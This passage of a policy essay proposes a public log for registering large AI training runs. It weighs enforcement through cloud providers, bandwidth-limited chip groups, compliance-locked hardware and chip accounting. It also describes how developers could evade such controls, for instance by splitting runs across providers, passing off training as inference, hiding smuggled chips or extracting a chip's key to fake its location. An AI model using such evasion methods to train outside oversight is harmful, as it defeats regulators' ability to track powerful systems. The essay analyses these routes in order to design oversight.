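Under a strict rule on release, then, the log would include many models that developers meant to sell but later kept back. It might have included GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned release OpenAI shelved. It would miss a model that a company or government intended from the start to keep for itself, because p is close to zero for such a model. Such a developer could also split its work into separate runs, registering the one for its product but not the one for its internal research model.

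The clinical evidence probably overstates how well registration would work for AI for another reason. Medical researchers build careers on publications, and trials need patients, hospitals and approval from an ethics committee. A private training run needs none of these. To cover runs that were never meant for release, somebody would have to refuse to let unregistered runs start.

### Who could refuse to start a run

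The United States briefly required companies to report large training runs in advance. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make companies report planned as well as current training of powerful models. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report large computing clusters and their locations. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that would cover plans for the next six months, but it never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The reports were for the government rather than a public log, and nothing stopped a company that hadn't filed one from training.

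A cloud provider could refuse to rent out a large group of chips unless the customer gave it an entry number. It could check the number against the size of the order without seeing what the customer ran. Example Labs' run would use 4,096 chips for 45 days, or 184,320 chip-days, so its entry number could cover about that many, and the provider would ask for an explanation if the company wanted more.

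If the rule applied to orders above 100,000 chip-days, though, Example Labs could split its run between two providers without showing either one a number. The providers would have to pool their records to notice, and even then a customer could hide the split by ordering through several companies. Scher and Thiergart worry about this kind of distributed training, in which perhaps 5,000 chips at each of several sites work together on one large run.

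They suggest a physical limit that could help. A data centre could connect 128 chips to one another at high speed but allow very little data in or out of the group. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but they would struggle to exchange gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights. Suppose the connection carries 0.4 megabytes a second, enough for about 100,000 tokens at four bytes each. For a 70-billion-parameter model, one full set of gradients at two bytes each would take

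140 × 10⁹ ÷ (0.4 × 10⁶) = 350,000 seconds,

or about four days, and a run needs thousands of such exchanges. A provider could offer only these restricted groups to customers without an entry number. Developers can compress gradients or exchange them less often, so the limit would need a wide margin, and better methods of distributed training would erode it.

None of this helps when the developer owns the data centre. The chips would then have to block unregistered runs. Baker and colleagues discuss "compliance-locked" hardware, which blocks forbidden uses instead of only reporting them. It would build on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could require a valid entry number before starting a large job. Such a chip could still be used for training, unlike one that loads only logged weights, because the entry number stays the same while the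 weights change.

The chip would also have to verify that it was running the registered job, or a developer could register a small run and use its number for a different job. Baker and colleagues list this check as an unsolved problem, and they expect determined attackers could break current security features. Many existing chips might need replacing. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about a separate secure processor beside each chip, which could record the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

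### Claiming that no other run took place

Even if every cloud provider asked for an entry number, a complete-looking log wouldn't prove that there were no other runs. Someone has to account for the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe the argument a data centre would make: inspectors check what its chips did, and then show that too few unchecked chip-hours remain for a violation. In symbols, the claim holds if

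U × f < T,

where U is the number of chip-days nobody has accounted for, f is the compute a chip can do in a day, and T is the size of run to be ruled out.

At 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days. If a country has 500,000 such chips, they provide 50 million chip-days over 100 days, so inspectors would have to account for more than 94 per cent of those chip-days to rule out a hidden run. But a violator could spread the run over a year, when the same chips provide 182.5 million chip-days. Inspectors would then have to account for more than 98 per cent, because about 8,000 chips, or 1.6 per cent of the total, could complete the run in that time.

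That calculation covers every kind of work the chips do. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to verify declared inference and non-AI work as well as registered training runs, because a violator could describe forbidden training as serving customers or as weather forecasting.

It also covers only chips that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues divide hidden chips into undeclared clusters inside known AI data centres, clusters at separate sites, and large collections scattered over many places. In the example, 10,000 smuggled chips could complete the run in about 290 days. A violator could also combine a few hidden chips with a little unaccounted time in known data centres, staying below the limit in each. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting each data centre's limit at half the overall threshold.

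Tracking chips from the factory onward, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, would reduce the number that could be hidden. If governments let them in, inspectors could start now by counting the chips in data centres and installing cameras to check that they stay there. For new chips, servers around the world could instead estimate each chip's location by sending it signals and timing the replies. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from the server. This works only if the chip's private key stays inside it, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

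Inspectors would never be certain that no unregistered run above a given size took place in a given period, but they might settle for 90 per cent confidence. A fixed size threshold would also become less meaningful each year, as better algorithms got more capability out of the same compute.

The public log would still make their work easier. It would give them a list of runs in advance, which a developer couldn't adjust to fit what they found. If they found a large run without an entry, they could treat that as a violation without first showing that the model was dangerous.

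### Cost, secrecy and power

Drug companies raised the first two objections before 2005. The ICMJE expected them to argue that registration would cause bureaucratic delays and let competitors see their research plans, and replied that greater public confidence would make up for these drawbacks. Laine and colleagues later recalled "much angst" among researchers and sponsors, followed by an "overwhelming" response. They aren't neutral judges, because they were the editors who had made the rule, but the growth of the registries suggests that most sponsors could tolerate the rule.

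Filling in an opening entry would cost very little compared with a large run. Registration would be a greater burden on research that doesn't follow a plan, since developers restart runs, change the data halfway and try many small experiments. The journals feared slowing innovation, so they at first exempted early safety trials and let editors decide case by case on exploratory ones. They began requiring registration of the early trials in July 2008. A training log could start the same way, with a high compute threshold and dated amendments to existing entries. Accounting for every chip would cost far more, and few governments would pay for it without a treaty to enforce.

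Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than the clinical precedent suggests. An entry made at release describes a model that rivals can already use, but an entry made before training might reveal months ahead that a company was planning its largest run yet. The developer could publish only its name, the date and a broad size range, and commit to the rest with a hash. The ICMJE rejects a similar compromise for medical devices, in which companies keep their entries in a "lock box" until the product is approved. Patients can't use a sealed entry to find a trial, but a monitor could count training runs without seeing the details. Sealing them would therefore do less harm in a training log, provided that a regulator could open the entry.

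The objection about power is the most serious, because a body that can withhold an entry number can decide who may train AI. A government could use that power to favour a national champion or punish a critic, and a chipmaker could use it against a competitor. Baker and colleagues accept that verification could centralise information and power. They would limit verification to very large amounts of compute and require several parties to approve any enforcement through hardware.

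The best protection for a log is to keep registration separate from permission. The operator would have to accept every complete entry, as certificate logs accept certificates from any recognised CA, and developers could choose among several independent logs. A government that wanted to forbid a run would then need a separate law and a decision that courts could review. But once chips could not run without a registration number, a future government would only need to change the conditions for getting one. That is a good reason to start with cloud providers and public entries, and to add hardware locks only once there is an agreement that can't work without them.
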